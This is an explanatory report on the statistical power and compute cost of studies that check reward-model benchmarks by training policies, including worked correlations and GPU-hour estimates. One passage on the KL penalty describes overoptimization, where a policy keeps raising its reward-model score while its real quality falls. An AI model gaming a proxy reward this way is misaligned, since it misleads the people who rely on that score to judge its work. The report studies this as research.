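# Statistical power and cost of studies that validate reward model benchmarks by training policies

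## How training a policy tests a reward model benchmark

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. People, or models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

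Developers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with known right answers. Running a benchmark requires no training, but a high score is useful only if it predicts that the reward model will yield a good policy. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the relation between accuracy and policy performance as still poorly understood. Researchers can check this prediction directly with a validation study, in which they train one policy per reward model, measure how good the policies are, and compare the results with the benchmark scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations along with such a study.

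### From preference pairs to a benchmark score

The raw material is a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The standard recipe, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and trains the whole so that the number comes out higher for the chosen response. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

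P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

R is the reward model's score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% probability if the gap is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 from one reward model doesn't necessarily mean the same as a score of 3 from another.

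A benchmark uses the reward model to score labelled responses. The reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the correct response highest. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when each prompt has two responses. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three incorrect ones per prompt, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room to distinguish weak reward models from strong ones.

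Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores the right response slightly above the wrong one counts the same as one that separates them widely. The benchmark's responses also come from a mixture of existing models, whereas in training the reward model has to score whatever the policy generates. For either reason, a reward model that does well on the benchmark could still produce a poor policy.

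### Training against the reward model

The usual training objective has two parts:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and π₀ is the policy's starting point, normally a model that already follows instructions. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the start, and its size depends on the KL divergence:

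KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], averaged over responses from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, which is one reason Lambert cautions that the common phrase "KL distance" does not denote a true distance.

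The KL coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy move further to increase reward. A KL budget is how far practitioners allow the policy to move in total. They limit this movement because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If training optimizes too hard against the reward model, the policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

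The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as follows (the symbol ∝ means "proportional to"):

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by the exponential of the reward divided by β. At β = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank all responses identically, earn identical benchmark accuracy, and still lead to different policies at the same β if one spreads its scores more widely.

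Actual training only approximates this solution, and the method of approximation affects what the study tests.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy repeatedly writes new responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the words of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a limit on each update, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. This limit is separate from the KL penalty and applies only to a single update, so the policy can still move far from where it began over many updates. Because the policy keeps writing new text, the reward model scores responses that are less and less like its training data, and any mistakes it makes on them affect later updates to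 the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the exact solution so that the reward appears as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a constant that cancels when two responses to one prompt meet. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the policy can minimise directly on a fixed set of pairs:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

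In its original form, DPO has no separate reward model, so a validation study has to add one. Frick and colleagues had each reward model label the training data. The starting model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model's top choice becomes the preferred response, with another as the rejected one. Only the order of the scores affects the training data, so their scale doesn't matter. But the reward model never scores anything the policy writes later, so a DPO study is a weak test of how a reward model holds up under sustained optimization.

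In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. As Lambert points out, this changes the sampling without training the model, though one can still measure the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. Some studies use best-of-n alongside PPO; *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its scores against both. Best-of-n is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark tracked best-of-n results much more closely than PPO results.

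### From policies to a correlation

The trained policies may be graded by human votes between pairs of answers, by tests with checkable solutions, or by another language model acting as judge. Each policy ends up with one number. For differences in that number to reflect the reward models, everything else should stay the same. In *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, four training conditions shared their prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget, and differed only in the reward model. The evaluators were also independent of the reward models used in training. This matters because a judge with the same biases as a reward model would overrate the policy trained with it.

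The study now has two numbers for each reward model. The invented figures below show how they turn into a correlation.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Policy quality | Accuracy rank | Quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 44 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 75 | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 51 | 1 | 4 |

Pearson r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The average accuracy is 70 and the average quality is 52. The accuracies differ from their average by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, and the qualities differ from theirs by −8, 3, 1, 5 and −1. Multiplying the two differences for each reward model gives 80, −15, 0, 25 and −10, which add up to 80. The squared accuracy differences add up to 250 and the squared quality differences to 100, so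 r = 80 / √(250 × 100) ≈ 0.51.

Spearman rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The two rankings of the five reward models differ by 0, 2, 0, 1 and 3 places, and the squares of those differences add up to 14. With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.30.

The Pearson correlation (0.51) is higher than the Spearman correlation (0.30) mostly because of reward model A, which contributes 80 to the Pearson sum while the other four contributions sum to zero. Spearman uses only A's last-place rank and ignores the 7-point gap between its policy and the next worst. A developer picking the best reward model from a shortlist cares most about the order near the top, but in this table the benchmark's top-ranked model, E, produced the second-worst policy.

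Published correlations can look far more decisive than these. In *R-Align* (2026), plain accuracy on one preference dataset has a Pearson r of 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies, while a stricter score that also accounts for the reward model's reasoning reaches 0.947. The strength of the evidence from such a difference depends on how many reward models were used to calculate the correlations. Two statistical ideas quantify this dependence.

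A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true correlation, which is the correlation we would measure with an unlimited number of similar reward models. The method for computing a 95% interval produces one that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the r of 0.51 in the table, the usual approximation gives an interval from about −0.68 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from a strongly misleading benchmark to a nearly perfect one.

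Power is the probability that a study detects a relationship of a given size if that relationship exists. A study with 20% power for a true correlation of 0.5 will miss it four times out of five, so a null result from such a study is very weak evidence against a benchmark. Low power also inflates the correlations reported in positive results, because only an unusually large correlation reaches significance in a small study.

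### The reward model is the unit of analysis

The sample size in these studies is the number of reward models. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 human votes but trained policies with nine reward models, so their correlations are computed from nine points.

More votes on a policy make its point's vertical position more precise, and more benchmark prompts do the same for the horizontal position. A reward model that is right on 70% of 2,000 independent prompts has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1 percentage point, and 20,000 prompts would cut that to about 0.3. More prompts or votes don't add points, because every prompt measures the same reward model and every vote on a policy judges the product of the same training run. The correlation describes how benchmark scores and policy results vary together across reward models, so another thousand votes on policy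 D can't substitute for testing a sixth reward model.

The same rule applies to repeat training runs. Training three policies against each of five reward models gives 15 policies and a better estimate of each reward model's average effect, but still only five data points. Treating the 15 policies as separate observations would make the confidence interval much narrower than it should be.

### Where noise enters

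Chance affects the result at five places, starting with the choice of reward models. A study uses a sample, often chosen for convenience, of all the reward models that a benchmark might have to rank. Removing reward model A from the table changes both correlations from positive to −0.40.

Reward models trained with the same recipe can also differ because of the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models in which the two models in each pair share a base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. In both pairs, the benchmark scores differ by about one point, and the higher-scoring reward model produced the slightly worse policy after PPO.

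Policy training is random too, since the seed affects which responses the policy samples and learns from. Suppose that a second run against reward model E had produced a policy quality of 58 instead of 51. Pearson r would rise from 0.51 to 0.85 and the Spearman correlation from 0.30 to 0.90, with no change to the benchmark or to any reward model. In image editing, *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated its reinforcement learning with three seeds and found an average gain of 0.95 over the untrained model on one test, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard deviation is small relative to that gain, but a validation study compares trained policies with one another, so whether 0.06 is small there depends on how far apart their scores are.

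Researchers also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved state of the policy, to grade. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Picking the best of several noisy results biases the score upward. The highest of five independent measurements of the same quantity is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value. If every reward model gets the same number of tries and the noise is equal, all the scores rise by roughly the same amount, which has little effect on a correlation. But if some reward models get more tries than others, their policies look better for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

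The last step, evaluation, adds noise because the set of test prompts is finite, the policy's answers are sampled randomly, and voters or judges disagree. *Joint Reward Modeling* averages its benchmark scores over five inference seeds, which vary the sampling of outputs from a finished model, and treats these separately from the three training seeds. Spending more on votes, prompts or inference seeds reduces only evaluation noise. If an unlucky training run produced a poor policy, a larger evaluation will only measure that policy more precisely.

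## What one data point costs and why studies stay small

Every data point in a validation study needs at least one trained policy, and a study that also wants to measure training noise needs several. Suppose a study covers M reward models and trains policies with S seeds at each of H hyperparameter settings. If each training run costs T and each evaluation costs E, then:

total cost = M × S × H × (T + E) + M × C

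C is the cost of obtaining one reward model, which is close to zero for a model that anyone can download. Costs shared by all runs, such as preparing the starting policy, are added once. These studies are expensive because the number of runs multiplies. With three seeds and three KL coefficients, each reward model needs nine training runs but still contributes one data point.

T is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Published PPO runs took from a few hundred to several thousand GPU-hours. DPO needs far fewer, and the best-known validation study used it.

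### Nine reward models with DPO

Frick and colleagues took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They took another 500 from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 500 from the MATH collection of competition problems. The starting policy, Meta's open-weight chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of the 8,000 prompts, 128,000 in total. All the reward models worked from the same responses, so the researchers had to generate them only once.

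Each of the nine reward models then scored all 128,000 responses, and the response it scored highest for each prompt became the preferred one. To pick the rejected response, the researchers drew a rank at random and took the response at that rank. They used the same random draw for every reward model so that luck could not favour one over another. This gave each reward model its own set of 8,000 pairs, and DPO training on each set produced nine policies in total. In the formula, M is 9 and both S and H are 1.

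The nine policies were tested on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes, each comparing two models, which gave about 2,032 comparisons per model. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes ranged from 1172 for the worst trained policy to 1216 for the best, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either side. On Chatbot Arena's Elo-style scale, a 44-point lead means that the best policy should win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting policy's 1178, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

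Measuring differences this small takes many votes. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so narrowing the intervals to 5 points either side would take about 49,000 votes, or 24 days at the same pace. The differences were small partly because Frick and colleagues picked popular, high-scoring, general-purpose reward models, expecting those to be the hardest to tell apart.

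The study covered only nine reward models because of cost; its paper calls the combination of training and human evaluation "exceedingly expensive". DPO training was probably the smaller part of that cost, since one pass over 8,000 pairs covers only 16,000 responses, while a typical PPO run covers hundreds of thousands. A good share of the effort must have gone into scoring 128,000 responses with every reward model, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters, and then collecting the human votes.

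Frick and colleagues used DPO, which is cheaper than PPO, and acknowledge that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization or may need different qualities in a reward model. They therefore limit their findings to the one starting policy and the one training method they used.

### What a PPO run costs

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published compute figures for PPO with preference reward models. The paper introduces POLAR, a family of reward models that first learn to recognise whether two responses come from the same policy, and compares two POLAR models with five existing reward models by training policies against all seven. Each run with a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs about 48 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Each run with a 32-billion-parameter policy took 64 GPUs about 72 hours,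 or 4,608 GPU-hours.

The comparison used three of the smaller policies and one of the larger, so testing a single reward model on all four took 9,216 GPU-hours. Testing all seven reward models this way would take 64,512. But POLAR needs a reference answer to compare each response with, so for fairness Dou and colleagues trained with each of the five rival reward models twice, once with the reference answer in its prompt and once without. That makes 12 runs per policy instead of seven, or about 110,600 GPU-hours for one seed. They averaged over "multiple random seeds" without saying how many, and even two would take about 221,000 GPU-hours.

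The more recent *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports runs that used much less compute. Li and colleagues trained a policy with 4 billion parameters for 300 steps on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Standard PPO took 388 GPU-hours with responses capped at 5,120 tokens (word fragments) and 327 with a cap of 4,096. Their own method took the least, 264. PPO normally trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. Li and colleagues froze a well-trained critic and used its predictions as the reward, so they spent no compute on updating it.

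None of those runs involved a preference reward model. The task was mathematics, and in standard PPO a program checked each final answer. The runs also had no KL penalty, so the computer never had to calculate the starting policy's probabilities for each response. A validation study would normally need both. Li and colleagues' timings allow a rough correction:

| Part of one PPO step | Median seconds |
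|---|---|
| Writing responses | 181 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Calculating the policy's own probabilities | 43 |
| Calculating the critic's predictions | 38 |
| Whole step, including minor items | 582 |

Scoring with a reward model the same size as the policy should take about as long as computing the critic's predictions, and the KL penalty should take about as long as computing the policy's probabilities. Together they would add about 80 seconds to each step and raise the run from 388 to about 440 GPU-hours.

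That still leaves a gap of more than three to one with Dou and colleagues, and training length explains much of it. Li and colleagues' 300 steps covered 307,200 responses, whereas Dou and colleagues made one pass over 1.25 million prompts. If each prompt received one response, their run used about 1.2 GPU-hours per thousand responses, compared with 1.3 for the standard PPO run in mathematics. The close match is partly luck, because the H800 is a faster chip, the policies were larger and the responses probably differed in length. Even so, GPU-hours per run are hard to interpret without the number of responses generated.

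The other terms in the formula are usually smaller. Fine-tuning a pretrained POLAR model with 7 billion parameters on human rankings takes 16 GPUs about half an hour, or 8 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning 17 reward models this way would take 136 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of one PPO run at Dou and colleagues' rate. This is why Malik and colleagues could train 120 reward models but used only 17 in PPO.

C can be large when a study's main contribution is the reward model itself. POLAR's initial training at that size used 912 GPUs for 175 hours. That is 159,600 GPU-hours, the same amount of compute as 104 of the smaller PPO runs. The method in *R-Align* requires a second model to check the reasoning behind every judgment the reward model makes in training. The researchers used an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters because they considered Google's Gemini-3-Pro too expensive for that many queries.

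Automatic evaluation takes little compute compared with training. In the 800-step run that produced Li and colleagues' critic, testing took 38 GPU-hours and training took 901, so E was about 4% of T. That run used two small sets of mathematics problems, and a broad suite such as Dou and colleagues' 20 benchmarks would take more GPU-hours. Grading several checkpoints per run, as Malik and colleagues did to find the best one, multiplies E further.

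### The price of a full grid

A more thorough version of the largest existing PPO study might keep its 17 reward models and add three seeds and three KL settings. The table gives the GPU-hours for that design and two smaller ones, counting only training.

| Design | Runs | At 264 per run | At 388 per run | At 1,536 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 reward models, 1 seed, 1 setting | 17 | 4,488 | 6,596 | 26,112 |
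| 17 reward models, 3 seeds, 1 setting | 51 | 13,464 | 19,788 | 78,336 |
| 17 reward models, 3 seeds, 3 settings | 153 | 40,392 | 59,364 | 235,008 |

The column for 388 is a better guide than the one for 264, because the lower rate depends on a frozen critic that replaces the reward model under test. Assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour, the full grid would cost about $119,000 at the mathematics rate and $470,000 at Dou and colleagues' rate. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, it would take about 705,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.4 million.

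At Dou and colleagues' rate, one data point takes 1,536 GPU-hours if it comes from a single run and 13,824 if it comes from the full set of nine. A group with the compute for 153 runs can therefore test far fewer reward models if it repeats runs for each one. The 388 and 1,536 GPU-hour runs each took about two days, on 8 and 32 GPUs respectively, so a group that can do only one run at a time would need about ten months to finish all 153.

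Li and colleagues faced the same constraint at a smaller scale. They said the expense of their runs kept them from testing larger models or tasks other than reasoning.

### Limits that a larger budget does not remove

Some reward models are hard to include whatever the budget, because they don't fit easily into the training software. A tokenizer splits text into numbered fragments, and model families differ in how they split and number text. During PPO, the policy produces each response as a list of these numbers. A reward model with the same tokenizer can score the list directly. If the reward model has a different tokenizer, the same numbers correspond to different text, so the software has to convert the response back into text, format it for the reward model and split it again.

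Malik and colleagues judged this too complicated and used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer. Of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models they trained, the one with the highest benchmark score (73.3) was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so they could not use it in the PPO experiment. The same rule would have excluded four of the nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' study, those from the InternLM, Gemma and Nemotron families. DPO avoids this problem because the reward models score the responses as plain text before training starts.

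A tokenizer mismatch between the policy and the reward model is an engineering obstacle, however. Dou and colleagues used PPO to train Llama and Qwen policies against reward models from other families, including their own InternLM-based ones. A study that excludes reward models because of their tokenizers saves programming work but has a narrower sample.

The size of the reward model is harder to work around. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 340 billion parameters takes up 680 gigabytes, which is more than a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, even without the policy and critic. A DPO study needs the reward model loaded only for one scoring pass, but PPO needs it for the whole run.

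A large reward model also slows every step. Li and colleagues estimate that reading a batch of text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and that everything in PPO except writing responses takes 16 per policy parameter. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 billion operations per token. A reward model with 70 billion parameters would need 140 billion just to score the responses, more than doubling the computation outside response writing. A larger budget can cover this, but T then depends on the reward model, and the strongest candidates are often the most expensive to test.

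Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict also raise the cost, because generating text is slower than reading it. In *R-Align*, the reward model compares each of the policy's responses with a reference response and explains its choice. In Li and colleagues' timings, generating the responses took nearly five times as long as the critic's pass over them. A written judgment of similar length would slow scoring by a similar factor.

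Human evaluation is limited by the supply of voters. If each of the 153 policies in the full grid needed the 2,032 comparisons that Frick and colleagues collected per model, the study would need about 155,000 votes, or 11 weeks of voting at the pace of their experiment. More GPUs would not speed this up. Paying annotators might, but they could prefer different answers than the volunteers on a public site do, which would change how the study measures policy quality. Most researchers instead use automatic tests or a language model as judge, which give results within hours but measure something other than user preferences.

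### Published studies compared

The table covers four studies that trained policies against several reward models and also measured those reward models on preference data. Dou and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between preference results and policy performance, but they reported both for their two POLAR models. The two models predicted preferences about equally well, yet the Llama policy averaged 56.3 across 20 benchmarks after training with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller.

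The seeds column contains the least information. Only Dou and colleagues mention repeating their runs, and they don't report how many times they did so or how much the results differed. Only Frick and colleagues report intervals, which are for their human-vote scores and cover voting noise but not training noise.

| Study | Reward models | Algorithm | Seeds per reward model | Measure of policy quality | Interval reported |
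|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | DPO | Not stated; one policy each | Score from 12,190 human votes | For policy scores; not stated for correlations |
| Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 17 | PPO | Not stated; best checkpoint over several settings | Average of 9 automatic tests | Not stated |
| Dou and colleagues, 2025 | 7, on each of 4 policies | PPO | "Multiple", number not stated | Average of 20 benchmarks | Not stated; no correlation calculated |
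| *R-Align*, 2026 | 7 | PPO | Not stated | Average of 8 benchmarks | Not stated |

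## How uncertain a correlation from a handful of reward models is

None of these studies gives a confidence interval that accounts for the small number of reward models behind its correlations. A reader can calculate one from the published correlation and number of reward models, using a method Ronald Fisher published in 1921. The intervals for correlations, power figures and significance tests that follow are this report's own calculations from published numbers.

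### From one correlation to a range

Suppose the true correlation is ρ and a study estimates it from n reward models. The estimate, r, varies from study to study with a standard deviation of roughly:

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1)

An interval of r plus or minus 1.96 of these standard deviations works badly for small samples. For r = 0.77 and nine reward models, it runs from 0.49 to 1.05, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The spread of the estimates also depends on the true correlation ρ, and is much wider when ρ is near zero than when it is near 1.

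Fisher looked for a way to rescale r so that the spread would be the same for every ρ. Rescaling stretches the spread by the slope of the new scale, so the slope has to cancel the factor 1 − ρ². It must therefore be 1/(1 − r²), and the function with that slope is the inverse hyperbolic tangent:

z = atanh(r) = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the estimates are nearly normally distributed, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where the 3 is a small-sample correction. The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and the hyperbolic tangent converts its endpoints back into correlations.

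Frick and colleagues report a headline correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the human votes on nine trained policies. Fisher's z is then 1.02, with a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.41. The 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 1.82 on Fisher's scale, which converts back to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. Benchmark scores would account for about 5% of the variance in policy quality at the bottom of that range and about 90% at the top.

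Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side of 0.77 would take 67 reward models. Running PPO once with each would use about 103,000 GPU-hours in total, at the rate Dou and colleagues reported for their smaller policies.

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training, so a study can include many more reward models. Malik and colleagues tested 113 this way. Each model picked from the same 16 candidate responses per prompt, and the average quality of the picks correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. The formula gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.91. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-n performance, but not that it predicts performance after PPO.

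Fisher's formula is approximate when n is small. It also assumes that the two quantities are roughly normally distributed and that the reward models are independent draws from a larger population. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because one extreme policy can dominate a correlation from seven or nine points, and reward models often belong to the same family and so are not independent.

Six of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models are pairs from the same series: two Athene, two InternLM2 and two Skywork. The Athene pair trained the two best policies and the Skywork pair trained two of the weakest, though the policies trained with the InternLM2 pair finished 31 points apart. If the nine related models provided only as much information as six independent ones, the interval for the correlation of 0.77 would run from −0.11 to 0.97, which includes zero. Many of the 113 reward models in the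 best-of-n experiment are also related, because Malik and colleagues trained them from a few base models and two datasets. If the 113 provided only as much information as 30 independent models, the interval for that experiment's correlation would widen to between 0.74 and 0.94, still well above zero.

### What nine reward models can detect

A researcher planning a study needs to know how likely it is to find a correlation that really exists. By the usual standard, a study detects a correlation when the 95% interval excludes zero. On Fisher's scale the chance of that is easy to calculate, and so is the number of reward models needed to reach 80% power:

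n = 3 + (2.80 / atanh(ρ))²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for 80% power. If the true correlation is 0.5, atanh(ρ) is 0.549. Dividing 2.80 by 0.549 gives 5.10, and squaring that gives 26. Adding 3 gives the number of reward models the study needs, which is 29. It would need 85 if the true correlation were 0.3, and 14 if it were 0.7.

| Reward models | Smallest significant r | Power if true r is 0.3 | Power if 0.5 | Power if 0.7 | Power if 0.9 |
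|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 8% | 16% | 32% | 72% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 9% | 20% | 41% | 84% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 12% | 27% | 57% | 95% |
| 14 | 0.53 | 18% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| 17 | 0.48 | 21% | 54% | 90% | over 99% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 35% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A study with nine reward models would miss a true correlation of 0.5 almost three times out of four. The largest PPO study used 17, which gives only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it. Policy-training studies of the sizes run so far can detect only a very strong correlation, around 0.9, with reasonable reliability.

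Low power can also inflate a positive result. With nine reward models, r has to reach 0.67 to be significant, so a study can detect a true correlation of 0.5 only by overestimating it. The 27% of such studies that reach significance would report an average correlation of about 0.77, the same figure that Frick and colleagues published. A true correlation much weaker than 0.77 could easily have produced their result, though this doesn't show that the true value is 0.5.

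Negative correlations need the same care. Frick and colleagues also report that scores on the original RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the human votes. With nine reward models, that correlation would have to be stronger than −0.67 to rule out zero.

### A rank correlation from six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* has an even smaller sample, with only six reward models. The benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers an answer that suits a particular user's stated needs over one that is just as well written but ignores them. To validate it, the researchers trained a small policy with PPO against each reward model, and a language model judged how well each policy's answers met the users' needs. The Spearman correlation was 0.3714 for PPO and 0.2571 for best-of-n. The correlations for two rival sets of personalized preference data were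 at most 0.1429.

The published scores are detailed enough to reconstruct the PPO figure. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Benchmark rank | PPO policy score | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5 | 2 | 0.142 | 4 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9 | 3 | 0.165 | 3 |
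| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8 | 4 | 0.093 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9 | 5 | 0.077 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 0.329 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 22, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 22 / (6 × 35) = 0.3714. With six items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.886 to be significant, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 4. About a quarter of the possible orderings of six reward models would agree with the PPO ranking at least as well as this benchmark did. The reward model with the worst benchmark score, which was barely better than guessing, trained a policy almost as good as the best one.

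Small differences in benchmark accuracy can also change the correlation. The Skywork models in third and fourth place differ by 0.1 percentage points. If they swapped places, the PPO correlation would fall from 0.37 to 0.26.

*Personalized RewardBench* reports confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy in each subject area to support its rankings. Each interval is based on between 767 and 1,074 pairs of answers and extends about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate. Because the paper calculated the intervals over the pairs "rather than over the six scalar RMs themselves", they don't show whether the correlation would hold for another six reward models. The gap between the two Skywork models is also far smaller than the intervals.

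The paper's most impressive figure is a normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.9265. NDCG gives a ranking credit for placing good items near the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the version used here, the best of the six reward models is worth 63 points, the second best 31, the third 15, and so on down to 1. The benchmark put the best reward model first, which alone guarantees an NDCG of about 0.90, even with the other five in the worst possible order. A random ranking would put the best reward model first one time in six. Identifying the best reward model is useful to a developer, but the benchmark did so here for only one set of six.

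### Choosing the best of many metrics

Each interval so far was calculated as if its correlation were the only one the researchers computed. Frick and colleagues computed many, because they wanted to find which benchmark metric best predicts policy quality. Their main results include a grid of five metrics on five tests with checkable answers and another of seven metrics on seven categories of human-preference data, for a total of 74 correlations, all from the same nine policies. They also repeat the analysis with human scores adjusted for response length and formatting, and try different ways of combining the categories. One combination, which gives most weight to each reward model's weakest categories, raises the correlation for accuracy to 0.80.

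Searching through many correlations tends to turn up a high one by luck. If someone tested 74 metrics on nine policies, and the metrics were unrelated to policy quality and to one another, the best correlation would typically be about 0.75. Even with ten such metrics, the best would typically be about 0.54. With 113 reward models, the best of 74 would typically reach only 0.22, so the same search is much less likely to mislead in a large sample.

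The problem is less severe than this because the real metrics overlap heavily. A reward model that is accurate on hard prompts is usually accurate on easy ones too, so the 74 correlations amount to far fewer independent attempts. Most researchers would also have chosen accuracy in advance, without searching through the other metrics. For plain accuracy on all the human-preference data, the paper's published scores give r = 0.71, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.93, which just excludes zero. The rank correlation, however, is 0.67, right at the edge of significance.

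The evidence for choosing among prompt categories is weaker. The correlation is 0.79 when accuracy is measured on coding prompts, 0.75 on hard prompts, 0.65 on easy ones and 0.57 on mathematics. These figures do not establish that coding prompts make the best test of a reward model, because each correlation has an interval far wider than the differences between them, and all four would shift if a single policy had turned out better or worse. The four positive correlations are also not separate confirmations, since they all come from the same nine policies.

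To account for the search without guessing how many independent metrics it contains, a researcher can shuffle the nine policy scores among the reward models at random, recalculate all 74 correlations, and record the highest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the best correlation tends to be when no metric is related to policy quality. Each shuffle preserves the overlap between metrics because it leaves the benchmark scores unchanged. Alternatively, the researcher can choose one metric in advance and test it on new reward models, but this requires more training runs.

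### Comparing two scores on the same policies

Benchmark designers usually want to show that a new score predicts policy quality better than an old one. *R-Align*, published in February 2026, makes this argument for reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. It compares label accuracy, which is ordinary benchmark accuracy, with a fidelity score that counts a correct choice only if Gemini-3-Pro judges that the explanation also matches a reference explanation.

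Label accuracy and fidelity can differ sharply. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons, the reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have nearly the same label accuracy, 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores are 30.6% and 44.5%.

The correlations with policy quality look decisive:

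| Preference data | Label accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| Human preferences from Frick and colleagues | 0.220 | 0.963 |

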